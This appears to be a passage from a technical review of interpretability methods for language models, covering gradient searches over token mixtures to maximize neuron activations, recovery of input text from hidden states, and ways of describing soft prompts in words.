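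Normalization breaks this guarantee. Suppose two tokens have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron divides its input by the input's length and then takes the dot product with (0.71, 0.71). Each token activates the neuron at 0.71, but an even mixture activates it at 1. With 100 tokens at right angles to one another and a neuron that weights them equally, the even mixture activates it ten times as strongly as any single token. BERT adds position and segment vectors before it normalizes, which weakens the effect because the vector for a mixture of many tokens is short. But such a mixture is still an input that the model never saw in training, and it may activate the neuron more than any real token.

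For GPT-2, *Language Model Features* tried applying a softmax to the weights at every step. The table compares the result for the first four coordinates with the best tokens from the paper's search over the whole vocabulary.

| Block | Search | Coordinate 0 | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Softmax, 117M model | cris | Cola | Cass | Holt |
| 1 | Every token, 117M model | Pwr | Claud | Peb | View |
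| 1 | Every token, 355M model | Ender | pmwiki | Cass | catentry |
| 8 | Softmax, 117M model | Geh | 20439 | expend | assetsadobe |
| 8 | Every token, 117M model | ItemTracker | watched | Peb | (@ |
| 8 | Every token, 355M model | refres | Flavoring | carbohyd | assetsadobe |

None of the softmax results match the best tokens for the same model, but two of them, "Cass" and "assetsadobe", match the best tokens for the same coordinates of the larger model. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since there are 50,257 tokens to choose from. Perhaps the softmax search actually ran on the 355-million-parameter model and the label on the page is wrong. If so, it found the best token in two of the twelve cases listed, which is far better than chance but still poor.

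The update rule may explain the poor result. It subtracts the gradient from weights that already lie between 0 and 1, then applies the softmax again. Even if one token had all the weight, a second softmax would cut its share to e/(50,256 + e), or about 0.005%. For any token to get half the weight, a single gradient step would have to push its entry about 10.8 above the others. Unless the gradients were that large, the input stayed close to the average of all token embeddings. The final choice would then mostly reflect the slope of f at that average, which is weak evidence of how the neuron responds to a real token.

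### Penalizing entropy

One way to discourage broad mixtures is to penalize their entropy,

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is zero when one token has all the weight and log V when all V tokens share it equally. The search maximizes f(e) − λH(p). In BERT, the entropy of a completely even mixture is 10.3, while that of an even blend of two tokens is only 0.69. So the penalty strongly discourages mixtures of thousands of tokens but is fairly lenient towards blends of two or three. It also ignores meaning. A blend of "sofa" and "couch" costs as much as a blend of "sofa" and "Tuesday", although the first lies much closer to real tokens.

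The penalty's effect on a single weight is also revealing. Its contribution to the gradient for xᵢ is

λpᵢ(log pᵢ + H(p)).

This is zero for every token when the mixture is even, so the penalty favors no token at the start. Once some tokens pull ahead, the penalty raises their weights and lowers the rest, which amplifies an early lead even if the leading token has little effect on the neuron on its own. Introducing the penalty late gives the search more time to explore, but the token leading at that point may still be a poor choice.

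### Gumbel-softmax

Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the mixture and divides by a temperature τ that falls during the search:

p′ = softmax((log p + g)/τ), with gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ),

where each uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and one draw of the noise gives 0.37, 1.50 and −0.19. Adding the logarithms of the weights gives −0.14, 0.30 and −2.49, so the second token leads this time. At τ = 1, the new weights are 0.38, 0.59 and 0.04. At τ = 0.1, they are 0.01, 0.99 and 0.00.

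The noise has this form so that the leading token is a random draw from p. Over many draws, the second token would lead 30% of the time. Early in the search, the high temperature gives smooth mixtures with useful gradients. Later, at a low temperature, each step feeds the model something very close to one real token, so the search tests how well that token works by itself.

By the end of the search, Gumbel-softmax allows only real tokens, so decoding loses almost nothing. Baeumel and colleagues object that this is the strongest possible constraint, since the search can't return an optimum that lies between words. That is a fair description, but getting a readable result means giving up those optima at some point. Gumbel-softmax still allows any sequence of real tokens, however ungrammatical, and doesn't ensure that the search finds good ones.

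### Success on a small captioning model

Poerner and colleagues provide the best evidence that this works. They rebuilt Imaginet with 1,024-dimensional word embeddings and two recurrent networks, each with 1,024 hidden units. Both read an image caption one word at a time. One predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene. They trained the model on 566,435 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

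They compared five ways of finding a five-word input for a neuron:

- corpus search
- free embeddings, decoded to the nearest words
- free token weights, with no constraint
- token weights passed through a softmax
- token weights passed through Gumbel-softmax

For the last three, they took the word with the largest weight at each position. They then ran the decoded words from every method through the model and recorded the activation. They visualized 160 randomly chosen output neurons individually, as well as groups of hidden units whose activations tended to rise and fall together.

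Only Gumbel-softmax beat corpus search, and it did so for both networks and both kinds of target (p < 0.001 in each case). In the paper's seven examples, its activations were 16% to 43% higher than those from corpus search. For neuron 315 of the visual network's output, the best sequence in the corpus was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44. Gumbel-softmax found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", which reached 64.46. (The misspelling comes from Imaginet's dictionary.) For the output unit that scores "umbrella" as the next word, corpus search found "a woman sitting under an" at 13.28, and Gumbel-softmax found "campbell lawn raincoat under an" at 17.54.

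In these examples, the best inputs for the visual network rarely contained words like "a" or "and", though the corpus sequences contained them. The best inputs for the language network sometimes kept a grammatical ending such as "under an". Poerner and colleagues conclude that the visual network mostly ignores such words and that the language network has learned some syntax.

The plain softmax kept the input inside the region that the word embeddings enclose, but its decoded words still did worse than those from the corpus, so leaving that region can't be the only problem. Gumbel-softmax adds both noise and a falling temperature, and it is unclear which matters more because the comparison doesn't separate them.

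The free embeddings had an average cosine of 0.24 to their nearest words, which is low but, unlike the figure for BERT, clearly above chance. By the bound in the previous section, a random vector in 1,024 dimensions would average at most about 0.15, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. So Imaginet's vectors pointed somewhat towards words, but not closely enough for decoding to work well.

### Failure on BERT

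Bäuerle and Wexler tried the same approach on BERT. They started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most and let it change anything from one word to the whole sentence. This should have been a good starting point, since the search could match the corpus by changing nothing.

The results were unpredictable. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence quickly turned into gibberish. For other neurons, the search ended at a lower activation than it started with. Even changing only one word did not always work. When the search could also alter BERT's opening and closing markers, it failed completely.

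Part of this problem is easy to fix. Their plots show both the activation of the mixture and the activation the model would give if each position were replaced by its top-ranked token. Recording the second number at every step and keeping the best input so far, with the original sentence as a candidate, would have prevented any search from finishing below its start. But it would not have made the search better at finding improvements, which was the more serious problem.

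A bug is also an unlikely explanation, because the same technique worked comparatively well when Bäuerle and Wexler used it to reconstruct a sentence from a whole layer's activity. They looked for the cause in two places.

### How the search lost "hands"

They first suspected that the falling temperature eliminated good tokens too early. To test this, they let the search replace one word in a sentence, then tried every word in the vocabulary in that position. "hands" activated the neuron most. But "hands" had a very low weight during the search, and by the end only the word pieces "##pile", "##gas" and "##gles" remained, none of which activated the neuron strongly.

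The gradient helps explain how this can happen. For softmax weights at temperature τ, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂xᵢ = (pᵢ/τ)(eᵢ − e)·∇f(e).

The dot product measures whether moving the current mixture slightly towards token i would raise the activation, not whether token i would activate the neuron by itself. Three word pieces could each raise the activation when added to a mixture but have no effect alone. "Hands" could add nothing to the mixture even if it activates the neuron strongly by itself.

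The factor pᵢ then makes the mistake hard to undo. A token whose weight has fallen to 0.0001 gets a gradient 1,000 times smaller than it would at a weight of 0.1, so plain gradient ascent barely moves it, even if the mixture has since changed in its favour.

The noise in Gumbel-softmax should help, because it occasionally gives a low-weight token the largest weight. But for a token with a weight of 0.0001, this would happen only about once in 10,000 steps. Bäuerle and Wexler describe the softmax and the falling temperature but don't mention the noise. If their code also left it out, the noise could not have helped "hands", and the method they tested on BERT was weaker than the one that had worked on Imaginet.

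### Neighbours that don't activate the neuron

Their second explanation is that some neurons respond to one token but not to its neighbours in embedding space. For one neuron that "for" strongly activated, they looked up the tokens closest to "for". None of these activated the neuron much, and none would have been among the 30 most activating words.

A more basic difficulty is that a gradient is useful only when activation rises gradually on the way to a good token. If the neuron responds only in a small region around "for", the slope everywhere else depends on other things and doesn't point toward "for". Lowering the temperature more slowly would help with "hands" but not with "for". A distance penalty doesn't help either, because it keeps the search near some token without favoring the right one.

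Bäuerle and Wexler show only one example for each explanation, so it is unclear how often either occurs. Later work on sparse autoencoder latents supports the second explanation. Cardoso and colleagues note that when a latent fires rarely and on a narrow stretch of text, the whole pattern may be a single token, which the search must find among the entire vocabulary. They also checked how well the gradient at a real prompt predicts the effect of swapping in another token. They sampled swaps from the gradient's top 1,024 suggestions and found improvements spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the highest ranks contained more of the largest improvements. So the gradient carries some information about distant tokens, but it is very noisy.

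The reason the method worked on Imaginet is less clear. Bäuerle and Wexler point to BERT's greater complexity, which is plausible but vague. The choice of target probably mattered too. Each output neuron of Imaginet is trained to score something specific, such as the word "umbrella", and many related words should raise that score. Training doesn't tie any single neuron inside BERT so directly to words. The other successful targets in Imaginet were groups of hidden units, and Baeumel and colleagues also did far better with groups than with single neurons. No study has yet shown Gumbel-softmax reliably beating corpus search on single inner neurons of a transformer.

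### Newer relaxations

Graham and colleagues describe soft prompts and Gumbel-softmax as partly successful on smaller language models. Most later work searches over real tokens instead. Two methods from 2025 still use a softmax over the vocabulary, but neither searches for inputs that activate a neuron.

*Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) optimizes a feature's label as a softmax mixture of tokens. A second model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, uses the label to predict where the feature is active. The experiments used synthetic features that were either on or off at each token. The method needs a record of the feature's activations, so it could summarize the results of a corpus search but not replace one.

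The other method, from *GPT, But Backwards*, recovers a model's input from its output scores. It uses a softmax with a constant low temperature of 0.05. In tests on random inputs of up to ten tokens, the softmax alone recovered 23.4% of the inputs exactly, slightly fewer than the 24.6% recovered with free embeddings. The full method recovered 79.5%. It also shrinks all the token weights by 10% at every step, regularly clears the optimizer's memory of past gradients, drops one of the optimizer's usual corrections, and occasionally restarts from new random weights. Without the shrinking, it recovered only 20.0%.

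These additions seem well suited to the problem with "hands". Shrinking the weights limits how far any token can fall behind the others, and the optimizer, a version of Adam, enlarges the steps of tokens with small gradients. Nobody appears to have tried these additions on a neuron, but they might bring back tokens that a falling temperature would have eliminated permanently. They would not help much with a neuron that responds to "for" and to nothing near it.

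## Why is a whole pattern of activity easier to recover than one neuron's maximum?

Searching embedding space works much better for reproducing a recorded pattern of activity than for maximizing one neuron. If the pattern came from real text, at least one sequence of real tokens reproduces it exactly, and if the pattern also contains enough numbers, few other inputs come close. The embeddings that maximize a single neuron need not correspond to any real text.

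### Counting constraints

Suppose a word gave one of BERT's neurons an activation of 1.28, and we want to find the word from this number. A free vector has 768 adjustable numbers, but the activation gives us only one equation, so the solutions form a surface with 767 dimensions. The word is one point on that surface, but a gradient search stops at the first point it reaches there, which will almost never be the word.

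Each further neuron adds an equation, which normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions. With 250 neurons, 518 dimensions remain, and it takes about 768 equations to reduce the solutions to isolated points. Maximizing a single neuron may also lead to an isolated point, but that point need not be a word's embedding.

Fewer neurons are needed if the search considers only real tokens. One neuron's activation, recorded to enough decimal places, would probably differ for nearly all of BERT's tokens. Recording more neurons makes the differences easier to detect. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) shows that keeping k out of d dimensions preserves about √(k/d) of the distance between two prompts' internal vectors, if prompts differ equally in all directions. For d = 768, that is about 4% with one dimension and 41% with 128. Measurements on ten models with k = 128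 roughly followed this rule.

Even 768 equations may not be enough in practice, because some of them can be nearly redundant. For a small move away from the right vector, the squared mismatch with the recorded activity is about

Σ σᵢ²δᵢ²,

where δᵢ is the distance moved along the i-th of 768 perpendicular directions, and σᵢ is how sensitive the activity is to that direction. If σᵢ is 0.001, a move of 10 adds only 0.0001 to the mismatch. A search can therefore match the activity almost perfectly and still be far from the right token.

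### Groups of neurons in BERT

Baeumel and colleagues tested whether groups of neurons give more readable results than single neurons. They chose 100 target words, 80 at random and 20 by hand to include common ones, and fed each to BERT on its own. For each word, they picked the k neurons it activated most, then optimized a free vector to maximize the group's average activation.

Absolute selection ranks neurons by their activation, while relative selection first divides each neuron's activation by the highest activation that any word in the vocabulary produces in it. The last two columns of the table are for relative selection.

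| Neurons in group | Target is nearest word (absolute) | Target is nearest word (relative) | Cosine with target | Activation from optimized vector ÷ activation from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0% | 0.008 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 22% | 48% | 0.085 | 2.8 |
| 250 | 36% | 67% | 0.207 | 1.9 |
| 450 | 53% | 65% | 0.266 | 1.7 |

Relative selection probably did better with 100 and 250 neurons because it skips neurons that respond strongly to almost every word. The successes look convincing; with 250 neurons, for example, the words nearest to the vector for "crowd" were "crowd", "crowds", "audience" and "audiences". When the search missed the target, the nearest words were often random and mostly symbols.

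Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the method works in principle for language models, which seems right. They found that the activation gap fell from 33-fold for single neurons to 1.7-fold for groups of 450. They therefore suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons, and that words may be suitable interpretations of some groups.

### Does BERT need 250 neurons to encode a word?

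The problem is that the word itself determined which neurons were in its group. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem circular, and a simple calculation shows how large an effect the selection alone can produce.

The count of constraints doesn't apply directly here, because the search maximized an average, which is one number, and did not try to match 250 separate values. But averaging can also lead back to the word. Suppose neuron i has activation wᵢ·v, where wᵢ is a random direction of length 1. The group's average is then w̄·v, where w̄ is the mean of the wᵢ, and the best vector of a given length points along w̄. Because the word activates all the chosen neurons strongly, each wᵢ leans slightly towards the word's embedding. Call the average size of this lean a. The remaining parts of the wᵢ point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, so the cosine between w̄ and the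 word is about

a / √(a² + (1 − a²)/k).

If we choose the top 250 of 9,216 such neurons, a is about 0.083 and the cosine is about 0.80. With the top 10, a is about 0.12 and the cosine is 0.36. Both cosines are far above the roughly 0.15 between a random vector and its closest word. So the search would also recover the target from neurons with random weights, which have learned nothing about any word.

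The activation gap would shrink for these random neurons too. The best vector would activate a group of 250 only about 1.3 times as strongly as a word vector of the same length, compared with about seven times for a single neuron and its best word. In BERT, the gap shrank because activation from the optimized vectors fell from 42.5 for single neurons to 1.16 for groups of 450. Activation from words also fell, from 1.28 to 0.69, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that words suit the groups better.

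In groups of 250, BERT's neurons did much worse than random linear ones, with a cosine of 0.207 compared with 0.80. The likely reason is that nonlinearity still leads the search away from words, especially when the group is small. This explanation also weakens the claim that 10 neurons are too few to encode a word. A direct test would be to run every word in the vocabulary through BERT and see which one gives the 10 neurons their highest average. If it is the target, the 10 neurons are enough to identify it, and the search failed to find it.

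The evidence for the upper end of the range is no stronger. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that 450 neurons may already be too many, but the drop from 67% to 65% is a difference of two words. They also conjecture that when the search missed the target completely, the group did not encode the word. If every failure is explained this way, no result could count against the method. Rerunning the failed searches from new starting points would help, because reaching the word from some starts but not others would point to a problem with the search.

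An untrained BERT would be a useful control here too, with new groups of neurons selected for it. If 250 neurons were still enough to recover the word, that number would reflect the geometry of the problem rather than how BERT stores words.

### Rebuilding a sentence from a BERT layer

Bäuerle and Wexler tried to match a whole layer instead of maximizing an average. They fed BERT a sentence, saved all the activations in one layer, and started a new search from a random sentence of the same length. The search used the same softmax mixtures and falling temperature that had been unreliable on single neurons, but it reduced the difference between its activations and the saved ones. A layer has 768 activations for every token, so judging by the number of constraints, there should be enough information to recover the sentence.

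The reconstructions worked comparatively well, and early layers were easier than later ones. Some words were reconstructed correctly from every layer. Others turned into words with related meanings in some layers: "sites" became "venues", "duties" became "interests" and "include" became "reflect". Commas and the words "for" and "and" turned into seemingly random words from fairly early layers on. Bäuerle and Wexler caution that their results were not completely reproducible.

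They take the near-synonyms as a sign that BERT moves from details to general concepts. This is possible, but the search may also have stopped early at a word that produces similar activity. An easy way to tell would be to put "sites" back in place of "venues" and measure the mismatch again. If the mismatch falls, the layer still distinguished the two words and the search missed the better one.

Bäuerle and Wexler also tried a target that no sentence had produced. They shifted a pronoun's activation along the direction that separates "he" from "she", left the other tokens' activations unchanged, and ran the reconstruction again. In one example from layer 4, "her" elsewhere in the sentence became "his", even though they hadn't changed its activation. So a search can return sensible words for an artificial target, at least when the target is a small edit of a real one.

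### Recovering text from hidden states

More recent work has recovered exact text from hidden states, the vectors that a layer outputs at each position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token in decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Llama.

For two prompts s and s′, let h(θ) be the squared distance between those states when the model has weights θ. The proof goes as follows:

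1. The model's components are smooth enough that h is a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane.
2. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different states, so h is not zero everywhere.
3. Random initial weights therefore miss the zero set with probability one.
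4. Gradient descent can't squeeze a spread-out distribution of weights onto a set with no volume, so the result survives any finite number of training steps.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same state.

The theorem holds even for random weights, so recovering a prompt from hidden states isn't evidence that the model has learned anything about the prompt's words. This adds to the doubt about the BERT groups, although the theorem doesn't cover BERT, in which information flows in both directions.

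The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions. It works from left to right, because each state depends only on the current token and those before it. At each position, it uses gradients to adjust a free vector to reduce the mismatch with the known hidden state, ranks tokens by their distance from that vector, and runs the nearest untried token through the model. If the token reproduces the state, SIPIT keeps it and moves on. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds, so the gradient was a good guide to the right token.

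SIPIT checks tokens throughout the search, whereas Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, let the vector move freely until the end, much as the neuron searches do. For each position in a 10-token prompt, they adjusted a free vector until the smallest GPT-2 produced a last-layer state close to the recorded one, then tested the tokens nearest to that vector in order of distance. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates.

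Słowikowski and Majewski credit the improvement to the longer list of candidates, but their tests suggest that the extra steps account for roughly half of it. The longer list also covers a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so some of the success comes from trying many tokens. Still, when the method recovered a token correctly, that token was typically at or near the top of the list within 300 steps. GPT-2's embeddings have 768 numbers, the same as BERT's, so the search could drift in just as many dimensions.

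Errors were most common on "the", commas, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to common function words having very similar embeddings, so that a small error can select the wrong one. Common words also have more chances to fail, so the counts alone don't show that they are harder to recover. Either explanation could account for the loss of commas and "and" in BERT, which Bäuerle and Wexler had attributed to those tokens being unimportant to the model.

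### When recovery fails

A unique answer can still be hard to find. Badger (2024), in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, ran 500 steps of plain gradient descent on all the embeddings of a text at once to match the last-layer activations of small transformers. The decoded tokens matched little of the original text. The same search worked almost perfectly on a network that replaced attention with a simpler way of mixing positions. The theorem shows that the transformer's last layer retains the information about its input, contrary to Badger's conclusion that most of it is lost. A better explanation for the failed search is that many directions in embedding space barely affect that layer, as with the small σᵢ above.

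The theorem also covers only real tokens. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) notes that several analyses have found transformers can map different continuous inputs to the same output. So a free vector might match a recorded state without being near the right token.

Recovery becomes much harder when the target has fewer numbers than the input. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained a network to rebuild 512 tokens from a language model's final hidden state at the last token, a vector of 512 numbers. The network got 5.0% of the tokens right, compared with 4.7% when the vector came from an untrained model. When Badger trained an encoder and decoder together to rebuild text, the decoder got 43% right from a vector of the same size. So a vector of this size can hold much more of the text than a language model stores there in an easily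 readable form.

*Language Model Features* defends its single-neuron searches by arguing that gradient descent on embeddings could hardly recover exact texts if the optimized embeddings did not resemble real ones. This is a good argument that gradients through embeddings can lead to real tokens, but it doesn't apply to maximizing a neuron. In text recovery, a real token reproduces the target exactly and any vector that doesn't reproduce it scores worse, whereas real tokens have no such advantage when the goal is to maximize a neuron.

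Researchers can also tell whether a search for a whole pattern of activity has failed. The best possible mismatch is zero, so Słowikowski and Majewski can run a recovered token through GPT-2 and see whether it reproduces the recorded state. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong reconstructions than for exact ones. An activation of 42.5 can't be checked this way, because nobody knows in advance how high the neuron can go or whether any text could drive it that high.

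## Can optimized vectors be read by other means than the nearest token?

Asking a language model to describe an optimized vector can work where nearest-token decoding fails. Most of the evidence comes from soft prompts trained for tasks, such as sorting film reviews, but vectors that maximize a neuron's activation may behave differently. Task prompts are easier to test because the researcher knows roughly what a correct description should mention.

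### The case against nearest tokens

To see how misleading the nearest tokens can be, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, picked texts that had nothing to do with a task. They then trained soft prompts to do the task while still decoding to those texts. The loss was

ℓ′(P) = ℓ(P) + (γ/L)·‖P − E‖²,

where ℓ(P) measures how badly the frozen model does the task with soft prompt P, E holds the embeddings of the chosen text, L is its length in tokens, and γ was 0.01. Each search started at E and ran for 2,000 steps on GPT-2 Large. The 62 chosen texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large corpus.

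The table compares these prompts with others of the same length trained without the distance term. The overlap score measures how closely the words of the decoded text match those of the chosen text.

| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, decoding to unrelated text | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two classes) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five classes) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
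| AGNews (news topics) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj (fact or opinion) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| TREC (type of answer wanted) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

A 94% overlap usually means that one word differs. One of the SST-5 prompts decoded exactly to a line of computer code. The loss of accuracy on SST-2 fell with model size, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

Geometry explains why there is room for this. Let D be the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other token. Under Euclidean decoding, any vector less than D/2 from the embedding decodes to that token, because every other token is more than D/2 away. Khashabi and colleagues decoded by dot product instead. The region that decodes to a token then has no outer limit, since doubling a vector doesn't change which token has the largest dot product with it. A single vector can also carry a lot of information,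 so a small region may contain vectors with very different effects. The trick worked poorly with four-token prompts, whose overlap was below 60%, presumably because so few vectors could not meet both requirements.

The experiment shows that decodings can be wrong, but not how often, because each search started at the chosen text and the penalty kept it there. A second comparison tests more directly whether nearby words matter. Khashabi and colleagues also made prompts decode to correct descriptions of their tasks, which lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for unrelated text. If a vector's neighbours determined its effect, correct descriptions should have lowered accuracy less. However, most of the drop for correct descriptions came from the Subj dataset. Without it, the averages are about 0.95% and 1.4%, so correct descriptions may still have a small advantage.

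Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, found the same disconnect in three models that link text and images. They started each new embedding at an existing word, usually one unrelated to the chosen object, and trained it to make the model generate, detect or classify that object. After every step, they moved the embedding back to within δD of the starting word if it was farther away. They trained 4,800 embeddings, one for each combination of 40 objects, ten starting words, four values of δ and three models.

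Performance stopped improving at δ = 0.5, where the starting word is still the nearest word to the optimized embedding. Starting from an unrelated word worked as well as starting from the object's own name. One embedding whose nearest word was "cat" made the image generator Stable Diffusion draw a vase.

Another of their embeddings started at "strawberry" and produced a sombrero. When Trabucco and colleagues used only the early layers of the text encoder, Stable Diffusion drew strawberries, and the sombrero appeared only once they included the later layers. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) similarly reports that soft prompts in language models mainly affected later layers, whereas written instructions and examples also changed the middle ones.

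The trained embeddings also transferred poorly between models. A linear map could convert ordinary word embeddings from one model to another with little loss, but most of the trained embeddings that stayed close to their starting words stopped working when mapped this way. They seem to depend on details of one model, much as adversarial examples do.

### Why neighbours can still look meaningful

Lester and colleagues reported earlier that the tokens nearest to a trained vector usually had related meanings. They studied the vectors that ordinary training tends to produce, so their finding is compatible with those of Khashabi and colleagues and Trabucco and colleagues, who showed what training can produce when someone steers it.

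The two findings also concern different relationships. Lester and colleagues found that the neighbours were related to one another, but that doesn't mean they described the vector's effect. Near-synonyms have similar embeddings, so the embedding that produced a picture of a vase might well have had a cluster of cat words around it.

Training may still pull vectors towards relevant words. In one of Khashabi and colleagues' SST-5 examples, a sentence about "passive sheep" decoded to "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the five class labels. This prompt was 53.6% accurate, compared with 51.2% for the one that decoded perfectly. The word also appeared in the line of code. These are only a few examples, but they fit Lester and colleagues' finding that class labels used as starting points often remained among the nearest tokens.

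The tokens nearest a task prompt may contain hints about the task, but readers can't tell from the words alone which are hints and which are left over from the starting point. Bailey and colleagues similarly warn that comparing soft prompts directly with text may mislead, because the two occupy separate regions of embedding space.

### Training prompts to be readable

Another approach is to change the training so that it produces a readable prompt. Patel and colleagues set two requirements: the decoded text should have the same effect as the vectors, and it should look like language. They measured the second by perplexity,

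exp( −(1/L) Σ log p(Pᵢ | P₁ … Pᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that GPT-2 XL assigns to each token given the ones before it. Predictable text has a low perplexity.

They first tried PEZ, a method that computes each gradient at the nearest token and applies it to a free vector. On yes-or-no reading questions, the best PEZ prompt reached 38%, the same as no prompt, while the best ordinary soft prompt reached 62%. They therefore never added the perplexity term to PEZ.

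They did add it to RLPrompt, which trains a small network to write prompts from real tokens, so nothing needs decoding and the first requirement holds automatically. On SST-2, accuracy with five-token prompts fell from 81% to 71%, and the example prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". Accuracy with a 15-token prompt fell from 78% to 69%, and the prompt became repetitions of "Site", "Manager" and "State". Repetition lowers perplexity because it is predictable, but readers learn nothing from it.

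Patel and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between performance and interpretability. That seems too strong, since the drop of about ten points came with almost no gain in interpretability. They also measured it on prompts of real tokens, so it is weak evidence of how much performance soft prompts would lose if they were made readable. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a soft prompt could also do its task well and decode to fluent text about something else.

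### Having the model describe a task prompt

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, skip the vocabulary lookup and use the model's ability to write. Their method, InSPEcT, works like this:

1. Run the soft prompt through the model and save the hidden state at each of its positions in one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists a few other tasks with their class labels and ends with a row of x's, one for each vector.
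3. Run the second prompt, but replace the hidden states of the x's in some layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text.

The second prompt is a list of task descriptions, so the model is likely to continue it with another one. For SST-2, Llama 2 7B produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions named every class label. Descriptions also generally improved as the soft prompts became more accurate during training. This suggests that the descriptions depend on the soft prompt, since guesses at common tasks would be equally good with a barely trained one.

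Ramati and colleagues compared the descriptions with the model's behaviour in three ways. The most direct was to use a description as the prompt. A description of SST-2 reached 75% accuracy, compared with 90% for the soft prompt, and one of Subj reached 62%, compared with 96%. For AGNews, a list of topics reached 8.4%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four classes. The model probably wasn't answering with the class labels, so the low score doesn't show that the description was wrong.

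They also looked for shortcuts in prompts trained on SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI occur unusually often with one answer. If 65% of the examples containing "outside" are entailments and the model labels 70% as entailments, the bias is five percentage points. When InSPEcT's output contained such words, the model's predictions were on average biased towards the matching answer. When it didn't, the average bias was near zero. The reported p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ is probably too small because the comparison pools many checkpoints of the same ten prompts. Biased words in the output and biased predictions could also both increase with training, without one explaining the other.

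The third check concerned SST-5, where descriptions often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral", omitting "great" and "terrible". Soft prompts with such descriptions often confused "great" with "good" and labelled half of the "terrible" reviews "bad". These errors are consistent with the descriptions, but Ramati and colleagues give no comparable figures for prompts whose descriptions named all five classes.

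InSPEcT may also be fragile. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) report that most choices of the two layers produce nonsense. Of the 1,024 possible pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, they chose the one whose descriptions best matched the correct ones on a set of training tasks. On new tasks with five related labels, InSPEcT still named none of them. For a prompt that sorted sentences by musical instrument, it returned a task about telling Shakespeare from Marlowe. That task is one of the example descriptions in Ramati and colleagues' second prompt, and someone who didn't know the right answer could easily have believed it.

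Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to translate soft prompts into text. For one version, they built 5,500 small classification datasets, trained a soft prompt on each, and taught the translator to produce the class labels from the vectors. It named 80% of the labels for prompts it had not seen. For the instrument prompt, it correctly listed "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum", but then added "harp, cello, banjo", which are not among the labels. The translations kept an average of 32% of the soft prompts' performance when used as prompts themselves.

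The translator is trained on descriptions of the task, not of what each soft prompt does. If a prompt solved its task through a shortcut, the translator's output would still be scored as fully correct for naming the official task. This makes the translator less suitable than InSPEcT for finding biases, though it names labels more reliably.

### Learned words

A learned vector may be easier to describe if it is used as a word in a sentence. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one new word at a time to Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding. Each training question ended with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and was paired with a response that had a particular property, such as being very short. They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, or asked it twelve open-ended questions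 about the word and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarize the replies.

To check a description, they put it in place of the new word and measured how far Gemma's behaviour moved from its default towards that in the training data:

(score with description − default score) / (training-data score − default score).

The table gives this figure for the new word and its descriptions. The last column uses the best of the synonyms tested.

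| Property | New word | Questionnaire summary | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The summaries did almost as well as the new words, averaging 83% compared with 92%. But Gemini saw Gemma's answers as well as its descriptions of the word. If every answer is one sentence long, a summarizer can notice that without any description. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with "like". The summaries may therefore partly describe behaviour that someone could see more simply by reading Gemma's answers.

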